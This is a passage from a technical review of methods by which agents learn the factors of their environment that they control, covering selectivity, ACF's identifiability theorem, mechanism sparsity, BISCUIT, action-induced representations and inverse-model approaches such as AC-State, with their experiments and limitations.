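The method described so far needs a fixed list of features. *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018), a survey, describes selectivity as a method for cases where the number of features K is known. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that the list has to be short and proposes replacing the number k with a *factor embedding* φ, a vector that stands for one way of changing the world.

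Let h be the features before an action and h′ the features afterwards. One network takes h and some random noise and outputs φ. A policy network takes φ and outputs action probabilities. A score A(h′ − h, φ) then measures how well the change that occurred matches φ, and selectivity compares this score with the average for other possible embeddings φ′:

sel(h, φ) = E[ A(h′ − h, φ) / E_φ′ |A(h′ − h, φ′)| ]

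If φ is a list with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, and the score is the absolute change in feature k, this becomes the original formula multiplied by K. Most of the experiments instead used a Gaussian score, exp(−‖h′ − h − φ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when the change equals φ and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows.

The Gaussian score favours changes that are easy to tell apart but, unlike the original formula, not changes that affect one feature each. This is because it depends only on the distance between the change and φ, which stays the same when both are rotated together. The paper notes that the network's output function, tanh, tends to place the embeddings at the corners of a hypercube. With two features, the corners are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a move that matches any of them changes both features. The original formula would give such a move a selectivity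 of only 0.5 for each feature. The horizontal and vertical axes of the world can still appear as perpendicular directions in the space of features, as the paper reports.

### A bound on information

Thomas and colleagues take the logarithm of this ratio and show that the result is tied to mutual information. For any positive score A,

I(φ; h′ | h) ≥ E[ log A(h′, h, φ) − log E_φ′ A(h′, h, φ′) ]

The left side is the information that the outcome h′ carries about the agent's choice of φ, given the starting features h. The right side is the new selectivity, averaged over the agent's choices.

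The proof begins with a known inequality for the KL divergence. For any suitable function T,

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ E_p[T] − log E_q[e^T]

Mutual information is the average KL divergence between the probabilities of the possible choices once the outcome is known, p(φ | h′, h), and their probabilities beforehand, p(φ | h). Setting T = log A and averaging over the outcomes gives the bound.

Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between φ = (1, 0) for a move right and φ = (0, 1) for a move up, and both moves always work. The outcome reveals the choice, so the mutual information is 1 bit. With the Gaussian score and σ = 1, a move right scores 1 for the correct embedding and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 for the other. The average is 0.68, so the selectivity is log₂(1/0.68) ≈ 0.55 bits. With σ = 0.5, it rises to 0.97 bits. If both embeddings led to a move right, the outcome would reveal nothing about the choice, and the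 mutual information would be zero. The average selectivity for σ = 1 would then be −0.17 bits, which is still below the mutual information.

Over a longer run, the total becomes a lower bound on *directed information*, Σₜ I(φ₁:ₜ; hₜ | hₜ₋₁), where φ₁:ₜ stands for all the choices up to time t. Directed information measures only how informative the choices are about the states that follow them, whereas ordinary mutual information between the series of choices and the series of states would also count the agent's reactions to what it saw. Thomas and colleagues interpret directed information as a measure of the causal effect of the factors on the features. This interpretation is reasonable here because the agent draws each φ itself using fresh noise, so its choice is an intervention given the current features. Empowerment is the maximum value of this kind of information.

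The bound shows that raising selectivity guarantees a certain amount of control. It doesn't show that each feature matches one factor. Any reversible transformation of the features leaves the mutual information unchanged, so only the choice of score can favor particular axes.

### Tests in small worlds

All experiments in the three papers used simple simulated worlds. In the first, the agent saw a 2 × 2 square on a 12 × 12 pixel grid and could move it in four directions. With directed selectivity, two of the four features learned to track x and the other two y, and each policy settled on one direction. A plain autoencoder reconstructed the images just as well, but its features did not track the two coordinates.

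*Independently Controllable Factors* repeated this test with unreliable actions. With probability p, the environment either ignored the agent's action or replaced it with a random one. The method still recovered the coordinates with p as high as 0.5, although it needed a lower learning rate. This is plausible because the coordinates remain more selective than the rotated features. Suppose the environment replaces half of the agent's actions with random draws from the four moves. A policy that always chooses "right" still moves the square right 62.5% of the time and left 12.5% of the time, so x has a selectivity of 0.75, while the rotated features still have 0.5 each.

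Bengio and colleagues also tried eight actions, including two identical "move down" actions, a diagonal move, and actions that changed the colour of the square. The features again came to react to specific actions. The two "move down" actions had the same selectivity, so the policy for that feature could use either.

Another test left out the reconstruction loss. The world contained two handwritten MNIST digits, one odd and one even, and eight actions moved each digit separately in four directions. For each of the digits' four coordinates, at least one feature varied almost linearly with the true value. Training with selectivity alone was slower than with reconstruction, but the encoder still learned the positions. Selectivity doesn't reward an encoder for recording which digits they are, since no action changes that.

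The tests of the continuous version used MazeBase games, shown at 64 × 64 pixels. The agent had four straight moves, one diagonal move, and a second "up" action. At each step the program drew 64 embeddings, acted on one, and used importance sampling, a reweighting method, to train the others on the same experience.

In a sample of 1,000 changes, the features formed four main clusters, one for each straight direction, and both "up" actions fell in the same cluster. Plotting the agent's possible positions by their two feature values produced a grid, with a gap at the cell that an orange block occupied.

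The clusters could also be used to predict the effect of a move. Adding the typical change for "right" to the current features and decoding the result produced an image of the agent one cell to the right. The difference between the features of a starting position and those of a goal could be broken down into a set of moves, but not their order, which an agent would need to get round an obstacle.

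Thomas and colleagues then trained embeddings of three-step policies, along with a network that predicts the features three steps later from the current features and φ. In the example they show, the decoded prediction matched the state the agent reached. In another example, on a 4 × 4 board over five time steps, one embedding appeared to mean "move down two cells, then keep toggling the switch". When a random action knocked the agent off the switch, the policy moved it back, which a fixed sequence of actions could not have done.

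### Where the training fails

Thomas and colleagues describe their learning algorithm as unstable for several reasons, including the large number of settings that needed tuning. They tried several shapes for the embedding space, including a hypercube and a sphere. They also had to multiply the inputs together, because networks that received them side by side often ignored one.

In the multistep experiments, the network that proposes embeddings consistently collapsed, producing only some of the possible changes. This outcome scores lower on the objective, since four equally likely and perfectly distinguishable factors allow an average selectivity of 2 bits, while two allow only 1. The problem is therefore probably in the search for a solution. Once the network stops proposing an embedding, the agent no longer gathers experience with it.

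Policies that were supposed to keep several actions open often settled on one. The original objective encourages this because a policy's expected selectivity is a weighted average over its actions, so no mixture can beat the best single action. Settling on one action does no harm once the features are right, but a policy that does so early stops testing the alternatives. Thomas and colleagues added a bonus for randomness to each policy's objective but still reported the problem.

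Requiring features to change independently may be too strict. In Taxi, the passenger moves only by riding in the taxi, so every change in the passenger's position comes with a change in the taxi's. If the two positions have separate features on the same scale, the selectivity of the passenger's feature cannot exceed 0.5.

The three papers plot individual trained models and report no disentanglement scores averaged over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how often training succeeded. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues write that the 2018 method had "limited success" in fully aligning its features with a two-dimensional grid. Their own method, which contrasts actions with a no-op, scored 0.996 out of 1 on a grid with four moves, but they did not run the 2018 method for comparison.

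### Which object does a feature refer to?

The founding papers also raise a problem that better training would not solve. If a world always contains one red circle and one green rectangle, feature 3 can always stand for the position of the circle. But if the number and kinds of objects change from scene to scene, there may be no circle or five of them. A policy for moving "the circle" then needs a way to specify which one.

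Bengio and colleagues connect this to the *binding problem* in neuroscience, the question of how a brain keeps track of which properties belong to the same object. Suppose an encoder has one feature each for red, blue, circle and square. A red circle with a blue square turns on all four features, and so does a red square with a blue circle. Both scenes have the same representation, so a policy that relies on it can't reliably pick up the red circle. Factor embeddings were partly meant to address this, since φ can act as a name that depends on the scene, but *Independently Controllable Factors* concedes that a fundamental problem remains.

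*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how far a representation solves this problem. It defines *binding information* as the mutual information between the representation and a list of the objects present in the scene, where an object is a particular combination of properties. If the two scenes above are equally likely, the list carries 1 bit of information, and an encoder with only the four separate features captures none of it.

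Huang and colleagues applied the measure to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch, along with a summary vector for the whole image. In scenes with several objects, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held almost all of it. This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from compressing a scene into one short list of numbers, as the encoders of 2017 did. But the study used images without an agent, and its results don't show how a policy could use the patch vectors to choose an object and act on it.

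### A second network for obstacles

The method of Thomas and colleagues can also fail to represent things that the agent cannot move. In *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, Yoshihide Sawada trained it in a world with a moving obstacle. The reconstructed images showed the object that the agent controlled but not the obstacle. A separate feature for the obstacle would have changed at the same time as the agent's object, which would have lowered selectivity. But the obstacle mattered for control, because touching it sent the agent's object back to its starting point.

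Sawada's solution uses two encoders and two decoders. One pair is for the controllable object and the other for obstacles, and the sum of the two decoded images should match the true image:

‖x − [g_c(f_c(x)) + g_u(f_u(x))]‖²

Selectivity applies only to the controllable features f_c. Sawada also adds 1/K to each share of the change before taking the logarithm, which avoids the logarithm of zero.

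When Sawada trained both pairs from scratch, they often failed to divide the objects correctly, since no labels assigned objects to pairs. Sawada therefore started by training the first pair alone. Selectivity led it to ignore the obstacles, which left them for the second pair to reconstruct.

The tests used images of 24 × 24 pixels in which all the objects moved by up to three pixels at a time. In a world with one obstacle, two of the controllable features correlated with the object's horizontal position (0.89 and −0.84), and the other two correlated with its vertical position (−0.85 and 0.88). In a world with three obstacles, the corresponding correlations all had absolute values of at least 0.97.

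Without the separate first stage, no feature in the one-obstacle world had a correlation above 0.48 with the vertical position. In the other world, some features followed the object's coordinates, but the network for obstacles reconstructed the object as if it were an obstacle. High correlations alone therefore don't prove that the two networks have divided the scene correctly.

Sawada also tested the features on a task with an external reward, in which the agent had to reach a corner without touching the obstacle. Over ten trials, agents that used both sets of features took fewer steps than the comparison agents.

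The method depends on its first stage. When Sawada ran that stage in a world without obstacles, the controllable features were later less accurate in the three-obstacle world, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. Sawada acknowledges that the experiments cover few environments. Adding two images together also works better for objects on an empty background than for scenes where one object hides another.

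*Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* also separates controllable features from uncontrollable ones, but without selectivity. One predictor uses the agent's action to forecast the controllable features, and another forecasts the uncontrollable features from their own previous values. The first predictor also receives the uncontrollable features, because an agent in a maze cannot predict where a step will take it without knowing where the walls are. Another network learns to infer the uncontrollable features from the controllable ones, while the encoder learns to prevent this. In a test with four small mazes, two features represented the agent's position and a third represented the layout of the walls. However, none of the method's losses requires each controllable feature to match a single factor.

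## When is an agent sure to recover the controllable factors?

A training objective can have several equally good solutions, and some of them may mix the true factors. *Identifiability* is a guarantee that, under stated assumptions, every optimal solution recovers the true factors up to their order and a reversible transformation of each one. A feature can therefore output x³ instead of x, because each value determines the other, but not x + y, which mixes two factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that no such guarantee is possible from still images of an arbitrary world. The guarantees discussed here add assumptions about what actions do.

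### Comparing each action with a no-op

The method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), assumes that an action changes only some of the factors. The rest follow the same probabilities as under a no-op:

T(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ T(sᵢ′ | s, a) · ∏ⱼ T(sⱼ′ | s, no-op)

Here i indexes the factors that action a affects in state s, and j indexes the others. The affected factors can differ from state to state.

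An encoder turns each image into features z₁ to z_K. For each feature, a network computes an *energy*, a score that is higher when the feature's next value is more likely. The energies add up to a model of the whole transition:

T(z′ | z, a) ∝ exp(Σₖ E(zₖ′, a, z))

ACF has no decoder. It trains the encoder and the energies with three losses:

- The forward loss is low if the energies pick out the true next state from a batch that also contains the next states of other transitions.
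- The inverse loss is low if the energies identify the agent's action from the states before and after it. Some other methods use this loss alone.
- The ratio loss is low if the energies can tell each action's transitions from those of other actions.

The ratio is T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, no-op), where x and x′ are the images before and after the action. Suppose the bulb changes with probability 0.95 if the agent presses the lamp's power switch and with probability 0.05 if it does nothing, while the colour changes by itself with probability 0.1 in either case. The colour's probability cancels, as the picture's did in the earlier example, so the ratio depends only on the bulb. It is 0.95/0.05 = 19 if the bulb changes and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19 if it stays as it was.

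The agent sees images instead of states, and it does not know how the camera turns one into the other. When factors are continuous, a camera alters probability densities because it stretches or squeezes the range of values. For example, if a brightness reading is always twice the true brightness, the same probability covers twice the range, so the density halves. In general,

T(x′ | x, a) = v(x′) · T(s′ | s, a)

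where v(x′) measures the stretching at image x′. (It equals |det(JᵀJ)|^½, where J holds the derivatives of the function that leads from images back to states.) The stretching depends on the image but not on the action, so it cancels:

T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, no-op) = T(s′ | s, a) / T(s′ | s, no-op)

The agent can therefore estimate a ratio that belongs to the hidden state without working out how the camera forms its images.

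A classifier can estimate the ratio. Suppose the data contain as many presses of the power switch as no-ops, and the classifier predicts which of the two led to a given transition. If the bulb changed, the odds of a press are 19 to 1, which is the ratio. If the agent had pressed the switch three times as often as it did nothing, the odds would be 57 to 1. ACF corrects for how often each action was taken by estimating the policy that collected the data. The classifier has no separate network, because the log of the ratio is, up to a constant, the energies for the action minus the energies for the no-op.

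### What the theorem requires

Matching the ratio does not by itself fix the axes. Take the lamp with two dials, for brightness and warmth. Suppose that an action raises the brightness by 1 on average, and that both dials also drift at random with Gaussian noise of variance σ². If the brightness rises by d₁, the log of the ratio is (d₁ − ½)/σ². Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, and let e₁ and e₂ be the changes in the rotated features. Since d₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2, the log of the ratio becomes

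e₁/(√2σ²) + e₂/(√2σ²) − 1/(2σ²)

This is a sum with one term per feature, so energies for the rotated features can reproduce the ratio exactly. But both of those energies have to depend on the action, while only one has to on the true axes.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues base their identifiability theorem on this difference. It assumes that the encoder is smooth and reversible, and it has four further conditions:

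1. The set of states is connected, and the function from states to images is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
2. Each factor has at least one action whose effect on it differs sufficiently from that of a no-op.
3. The energies match the true log-probabilities of the features.
4. For each action, the difference between its energies and those of the no-op varies with at most one feature.

If all of this holds, each feature is a smooth, reversible function of exactly one factor.

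The proof compares the log ratio's gradient g with respect to the true factors and its gradient G with respect to the features. By the chain rule, g = MᵀG, where M holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the factors. For an action that affects only brightness, g has one non-zero entry. Condition 4 implies that G also has only one non-zero entry, say for feature r. Then g is a multiple of row r of M, so feature r depends on brightness alone. Repeating this with an action for every factor gives each factor its own feature. Because the states are connected and the derivatives are continuous, the pairing of features with factors cannot switch from one region to another.

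Some of these conditions fail even in simple worlds. A bulb whose colour can't be seen when it is dark violates the first condition. The theorem requires continuous factors, but positions in Taxi are cells on a grid. The proof also relies on a state in which every factor responds to some action. DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door, has no such state, because the agent must face the key to pick it up and the door to open it.

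Taxi also has a problem with condition 4. Driving with the passenger aboard changes both the taxi's position and the passenger's. An encoder could replace the passenger's position with the distance between the two, which stays the same during a ride. But driving an empty taxi would then change both the taxi's position and that distance, so neither description satisfies the condition in every state.

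The largest gap is that none of the three losses penalises a solution that breaks condition 4, which concerns the solution that training finds. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that the ratio loss produces sparsity because the classifiers compete to capture what makes each action distinct.

The published procedure does contain such competition. The classifier for each action has to reject the transitions of all other actions and of the no-op. Suppose the agent presses power, presses colour and does nothing equally often, and a colour press changes the colour with probability 0.9. If only the bulb changes, the odds that the agent pressed power are about 17 to 1. If the colour changes too, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, because a colour press is now a plausible explanation. The best classifier for the power switch so depends on the colour. This could make some axes fit better than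 others, but it also moves the classifiers away from the ratio the proof assumes they learn. No proof yet connects the loss used in training to the sparsity in the theorem.

### Tests in three grid worlds

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested ACF on Taxi, DoorKey and FourRooms, a grid of connected rooms. The agent saw 32 × 32 pixel images, and each method used 150,000 transitions and five random seeds.

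They scored a representation by training networks to predict each true factor from each single feature. The R² of a prediction is the share of the factor's variation that it accounts for. After pairing features with factors, they computed two averages. The diagonal score is the mean R² of the pairs, ideally 1. The off-diagonal score is the mean of each feature's highest R² for any factor other than its pair, ideally 0. The off-diagonal score can't reach 0 in Taxi, because a passenger's position during a ride reveals the taxi's position.

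They compared ACF with three methods. The first, generalized contrastive learning, comes from research on independent component analysis. The second, Markov state abstractions, uses forward and inverse losses but is not designed to separate factors. The third is mechanism sparsity. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) proposed learning factors by limiting how many of them each action affects.

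ACF did better than all three in every world. In FourRooms, the agent can turn, so "forward" changes its horizontal position when it faces east and its vertical position when it faces north. ACF lets an action's effects depend on the state. Mechanism sparsity struggled to converge. It assumes the same pattern of effects in every state, so it treats "forward" as affecting both coordinates.

DoorKey was the hardest game, and ACF reached a diagonal score of only 0.57 and an off-diagonal score of 0.25. It did not recover the door's vertical coordinate, which the game draws at random at the start of each episode and then keeps fixed. No action can change that coordinate, so the theorem does not cover it, and its absence accounts for part of the low score. But an agent needs to know where the door is to open it. Mechanism sparsity partly recovered the door's position.

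Leaving out one loss at a time gave these results in DoorKey, with standard deviations over the five seeds:

| Version of ACF | Diagonal score | Off-diagonal score |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 ± 0.027 | 0.192 ± 0.028 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |

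Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that every loss is important. This is clearly true of the forward loss, but the evidence for the ratio loss is much weaker, even though it is the only loss that compares actions with a no-op. Removing the ratio loss lowered the diagonal score by 0.057, less than the standard deviation of the runs without it, and slightly improved the off-diagonal score. In this world, at least, most of ACF's performance seems to come from having a separate energy for each feature and predicting the next state.

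### Limiting the links between actions and factors

Mechanism sparsity drops the requirement that each action affect only one factor. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), a longer treatment by the same group, illustrates the idea with a tree, a robot and a ball. A remote control turns the robot's wheels, the robot can push the ball, and the tree can stop the robot or make the ball bounce. A graph records these relations with an arrow from each action to every factor it affects, and from each factor to every factor it influences later. A VAE learns the graph along with the features, under a limit on the number of arrows.

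The guarantee for actions requires that the model fit the data perfectly, that the actions' effects vary enough, and that the learned graph have no more arrows from actions than the true graph. Under these conditions, the feature for factor A can also contain factor B only if every action that affects A also affects B.

If the remote control is the only action, the robot's position gets a feature of its own, because the action affects nothing else. No action affects the ball or the tree, so the remaining features may mix all three positions. Lachapelle and colleagues call this *partial disentanglement*.

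The rule also shows which switches a lamp needs. With separate switches for power and colour, neither feature can contain the other factor. If the colour switch is replaced with a button that always changes both power and colour, every action that affects the colour also affects the power, so the colour's feature may contain the bulb's state. The earlier feature m, which records whether bulb and colour match, is such a mixture. The power switch changes p and m, and the new button changes only p. The descriptions (p, m) and (p, c) then have three arrows each, so counting arrows does not distinguish them.

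Actions that each affect several factors can still separate all the factors. Suppose three actions each affect two of three factors: the first and second, the first and third, and the second and third. For any two factors, there is an action that affects one without the other, so every factor gets its own feature. ACF's theorem does not apply to such actions.

The condition that effects vary enough is essential. If an action always moves two factors in the same proportion, a single feature can represent the combined movement, just as one rotated feature represented a diagonal move on the pixel grid. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example in which an action of strength a shifts one factor by a and another by a². The direction of movement then changes with the action's strength, so no single feature can represent the movement. The condition fails if the effects in this example are purely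 linear.

Influences among the factors can also help separate them, even without actions. If the robot pushes the ball but the ball does not influence the robot, limiting the arrows between factors is enough to separate tree, robot and ball, provided these influences also vary enough. If the robot also follows the ball, those two may remain mixed. Mechanism sparsity could partly recover the door in DoorKey this way, even though no action moves it.

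Like ACF, the method assumes that factors do not affect one another within a single time step. Lachapelle and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the steps are short, since no influence travels faster than light. But the assumption can fail with a slow camera, because the robot may hit the ball and the ball may roll away between two frames. Lachapelle and colleagues used synthetic data in their tests.

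### Treating actions as interventions

*Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover hidden variables and the causal relations among them from raw data. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, by Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, states that this is impossible from observations alone. It proves that, under mild assumptions, it is possible with pairs of samples taken before and after random interventions, even if the learner does not know which variable each intervention changed.

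An agent's actions might supply such pairs, but not every action is an intervention on a single variable. Cohen (2022) argues in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* that existing frameworks for causal modelling don't specify which behaviours should count as interventions. Pressing a switch seems to count, but driving a taxi with a passenger aboard changes the positions of both the taxi and the passenger, and whether that counts depends on which variables the learner has chosen.

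*BISCUIT* (Lippe and colleagues, 2023) makes a weaker assumption about actions. It assumes that each variable follows one mechanism when the agent interacts with it and another when the agent leaves it alone. For example, a moving object switches from its usual motion to another when a robot arm hits it. The learner isn't told which variables an action affects or when. A small network infers this for each variable from the action and the previous image, so the inferred interactions can depend on the state, as they must in FourRooms.

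The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* lists two main assumptions, that the mechanisms vary sufficiently, either between the two modes or over time, and that each variable has its own pattern of interactions. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) reports that n variables require at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The lamp shows where this number could come from. If the actions are listed as power press, colour press and no-op, with a 1 for each action that touches a variable and a 0 for each that doesn't, the bulb's pattern is 1, 0, 0 and the colour's is 0, 1, 0. A pattern with the same entry throughout gives no contrast between the two mechanisms. Swapping all the 0s and 1s doesn't produce a new pattern either, because the learner doesn't know which mechanism is which. With k actions, this leaves 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 usable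 patterns. Two actions allow only one pattern, so the lamp's two variables need three actions, which matches the formula. A world with 100 variables would need only eight actions, whereas selectivity needs a separate action for every feature.

Each of those eight actions would have to affect many variables at once, and the learner would have to separate the effects using finite data. BISCUIT identified the variables accurately in tests on three simulated datasets inspired by robotics.

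### Actions that reveal fixed properties

In all the methods so far, an action changes the factor the agent is to learn. Scientific experiments often leave that factor unchanged. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes *intervention*, which changes a specimen or process, from *acquisition*, which changes where, when or how an instrument measures it. The experiments of Muñoz-Gil and colleagues do not change an object's mass or charge, so their theorem shows which properties an agent can tell apart even if it cannot change them.

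The learner's features form an *action-induced representation*, and the learner predicts each experiment's outcome from a subset of them. A minimal representation uses no more features than each outcome requires, uses every feature for at least one experiment, and lets the features vary freely. The theorem states that, for any two minimal representations of the same data, the features shared by a given set of experiments in one representation determine the corresponding features in the other, and no other feature affects those corresponding features. The theorem also requires the set of possible feature values to be convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents.

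Suppose the features that two experiments share are held fixed while some other feature of the first representation changes. At least one of the experiments does not use that feature, so its outcome stays the same. The second representation's features for that experiment must then also stay the same, including those it shares with the other experiment.

The earlier example of an object with mass m and charge q extends to other sets of experiments:

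| Experiments available | What every minimal representation separates |
|---|---|
| Gravitational force alone, electric force alone | m and q |
| Gravitational force alone, both forces together | m only |
| Both forces together, never alone | Neither |
| Gravitational force, acceleration in an electric field | m and q/m |
| Gravitational force, acceleration in an electric field, charge | No minimal representation exists |

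The fourth row differs from the first because the acceleration in a field is proportional to q/m. An object with twice the mass and twice the charge has the same acceleration, so a single feature for q/m is enough to predict the outcome. In the last row, each outcome is one number and needs one feature, so the features are m, q/m and q. But q is the product of the other two, so it cannot vary independently of them. Adding an experiment can therefore mean that the theorem no longer applies to a learner, even though the experiment adds information.

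To learn such representations, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues built a VAE with two encoders. One computes the mean of each feature from the observations, and the other computes the amount of noise in each feature from the choice of experiment. The usual KL term penalizes information, so training adds noise to the features that an experiment does not need. They offer only a heuristic argument that this leads to a minimal representation, so the claim lacks a proof, as does ACF's conjecture about sparsity.

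The first test had four hidden factors. The outcome of one experiment depended on factors 1 and 2, and the outcome of the other on factors 2, 3 and 4. The theorem covers only factor 2, which both experiments share. Over 20 runs, the method separated that factor almost completely, and better than four other VAEs did. Factors 3 and 4 stayed mixed, and one of the other VAEs separated the remaining factors better on average.

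In the second test, a simulated object either collided with a heavier one or moved through an electric field. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues had expected the electric-field experiment to need both mass and charge, but the network learned m and q/m, as in the fourth row of the table. When they added a strong magnetic field that they treated as outside the experimenter's control, both outcomes depended on both properties, and each feature became a mixture. In the third test, the network learned to describe simulated pairs of qubits, the basic units of quantum information. It used 15 features for the 15 numbers that define a pair's state, and each feature served exactly one measurement.

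The encoder's input has to contain information about all the hidden properties. In the moving-object test, the input consisted of the paths from both experiments, so an agent would have to perform both experiments on an object before the encoder could describe it. *Causal Curiosity* (2020) proposed a way for an agent to find suitable experiments. For example, an agent that has learned to detect gravity groups the environments that seem to have the same gravity, then uses each group to study friction. The number of groups doubles with every factor, and a mistake about gravity would carry over into the experiments on friction.

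### The assumptions side by side

| Approach | What an action does | Main condition | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACF, by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues | Changes one factor, compared with a no-op | In the learned model, each action's effect involves at most one feature | All factors, if each responds to some action |
| Mechanism sparsity, by Lachapelle and colleagues | Changes a fixed set of factors | The learned graph has no more arrows than the true one, and effects vary enough | All factors or some, depending on the graph |
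| Paired interventions, by Brehmer and colleagues | Intervenes at random on an unknown variable | The learner sees samples from before and after | Variables and causal relations |
| *BISCUIT* | Switches variables between two mechanisms | Each variable has its own pattern of interactions, and mechanisms vary enough | All causal variables |
| Action-induced representations, by Muñoz-Gil and colleagues | Reveals properties without changing them | The learned representation is minimal | Features shared by a set of experiments |

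ACF suits an agent that can choose not to act and whose actions have separate effects. Mechanism sparsity is better when actions have overlapping effects that stay the same across states, or when the agent also needs to represent factors it cannot control. If effects depend on where the agent is, BISCUIT's inferred interactions fit better than a fixed graph.

An agent cannot check most of these conditions without knowing the true factors. It can measure how well it predicts the next image, but a rotated representation may predict just as well. An engineer can partly check ACF's main condition by inspecting the learned energies and counting how many features respond to each action. If many do, the theorem doesn't apply, though finding only a few would not prove that the other conditions hold.

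*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving the learner the variables. In simulated scenes such as rows of dominoes, the encoder learns from labels what each feature should represent, so the agent has to discover only which variables affect which. Observations alone may not settle this, because "A affects B" and "B affects A" can produce the same correlations. In a test with three seeds, adding either 1,800 or 3,600 records of interventions was enough to recover the full causal graph for the dominoes. Adding the same number of observations instead left six links without a direction. Choosing interventions strategically did not reduce the number of records needed compared with intervening on each variable in turn.

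Ding and colleagues' method made fewer errors in the graph than two alternatives on six of eight sets of tasks. On the other two, which involved balances and gears, it made more errors than the method of Brehmer and colleagues, which learns its own variables from pairs of images.

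## Can an agent learn what it controls by inferring its own actions?

An inverse model estimates an action from the observations before and after it. An agent has a record of its actions, so it can train such a model on its own experience, without rewards or labels. The features that help with this task are mostly the ones that actions change, so an agent might learn what it controls by inferring its own actions.

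Let f be the encoder, and let x and x′ be the images before and after action a. Training minimises

L_inv = −E[log P(a | f(x), f(x′))]

where P is the probability that the inverse model gives to the action the agent really took. Suppose that, in the room with the lamp, the agent chooses at random between pressing power, pressing colour and doing nothing. Without any features, the model can only guess, and the loss is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. At night, the features p and c bring the loss down to zero, because either the bulb changes, or the colour changes, or neither does. A feature for the flickering picture could not lower it further.

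Selectivity did not reward an encoder for representing daylight, but the inverse loss does. Suppose strong daylight disconnects the power switch, and the daylight is strong half the time. If nothing changes at night, the agent must have done nothing, but if nothing changes by day, the agent may equally well have pressed the power switch. The average loss is 0.33 bits with a feature for daylight and 0.46 bits without one, because the model then cannot tell day from night when nothing changes.

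However, the loss does not depend on the choice of axes. An inverse model can work from (p + c, p − c) as well as from (p, c), so this objective can pick out the parts of the world that respond to the agent without separating them from one another. It also doesn't penalise an encoder for keeping the picture along with the lamp. Methods that rely on it need another way to remove information the inverse model does not use.

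### A cure for misplaced curiosity

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used an inverse model to help agents explore. An agent can explore by rewarding itself whenever it predicts badly what will happen next. But it could then keep rewarding itself forever for watching a screen of random noise, which never becomes predictable.

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" proposes predicting the features of an inverse model instead of pixels. These features are meant to cover what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as another vehicle, but not leaves moving in a breeze. A forward model predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its squared error is the agent's reward.

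One test of this approach placed an agent in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game, where it had to find an object about 270 steps away. With white noise replacing 40% of the image, the agent that used inverse features, which are learned by inferring its own actions, still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had succeeded without the noise. White noise is easy to ignore because it has no connection with the agent's actions. The test also measured exploration rather than the content of the features.

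### What a single step cannot distinguish

An inverse model can predict every action correctly and still miss much of what the agent controls. Lamb and colleagues give the example of six states in a ring, s1 to s6, where one action moves the agent forward and the other moves it back. Suppose the encoder gives opposite states the same code, with A for s1 and s4, B for s2 and s5, and C for s3 and s6. A forward move always leads from A to B, from B to C or from C to A, and a backward move does the reverse. Each pair of consecutive codes identifies the action, so the loss is zero even though the encoder has merged opposite states.

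They found the same kind of error with a real robot arm, in one of the few physical tests in this field. The arm moved between nine positions in a 3 × 3 grid with walls between some of them. It took random actions for six hours, which produced 14,000 images. A television, flashing lights and nodding toy birds served as distractions.

A one-step inverse model ignored the distractions but merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions. The arm could not move directly between these three, so the model did not have to tell them apart to infer any single move. A network predicting the arm's true position from the learned features was right 86.75% of the time, compared with 20.82% using the features of an autoencoder, which also had to record the television.

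### Inferring the first of several actions

Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State (for Agent Control-Endogenous State), widens the gap between the two images. The model sees the images at times t and t + k, and infers only the action at time t:

L = −E[log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)]

Training draws k at random between 1 and a maximum K. Suppose the arm starts in the middle of a top row without walls and reaches the row below two moves later. Its first move was left if it ends at centre-left and right if it ends at centre-right. An encoder that merges these positions discards the information needed to infer that move, so merging them now raises the loss. On the robot arm, AC-State's features gave the true position 99.83% of the time.

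To discard the distractions, AC-State adds a *bottleneck*, which limits how much information the encoder can pass on. The encoder must output one code from a finite list, and training also penalizes information about the image that the inverse model doesn't need.

Lamb and colleagues prove that this approach recovers the controllable state under these conditions:

- There are finitely many controllable states, the image always reveals the current one, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
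- The current controllable state and the action together determine the next one exactly.
- Everything else may change at random, but it neither responds to actions nor affects the controllable state.
- The policy that collects the data ignores everything else, and it tries every action in every controllable state.
- The maximum gap K is long enough.
- Of all the encoders that minimise the loss, training finds one that uses the fewest codes.

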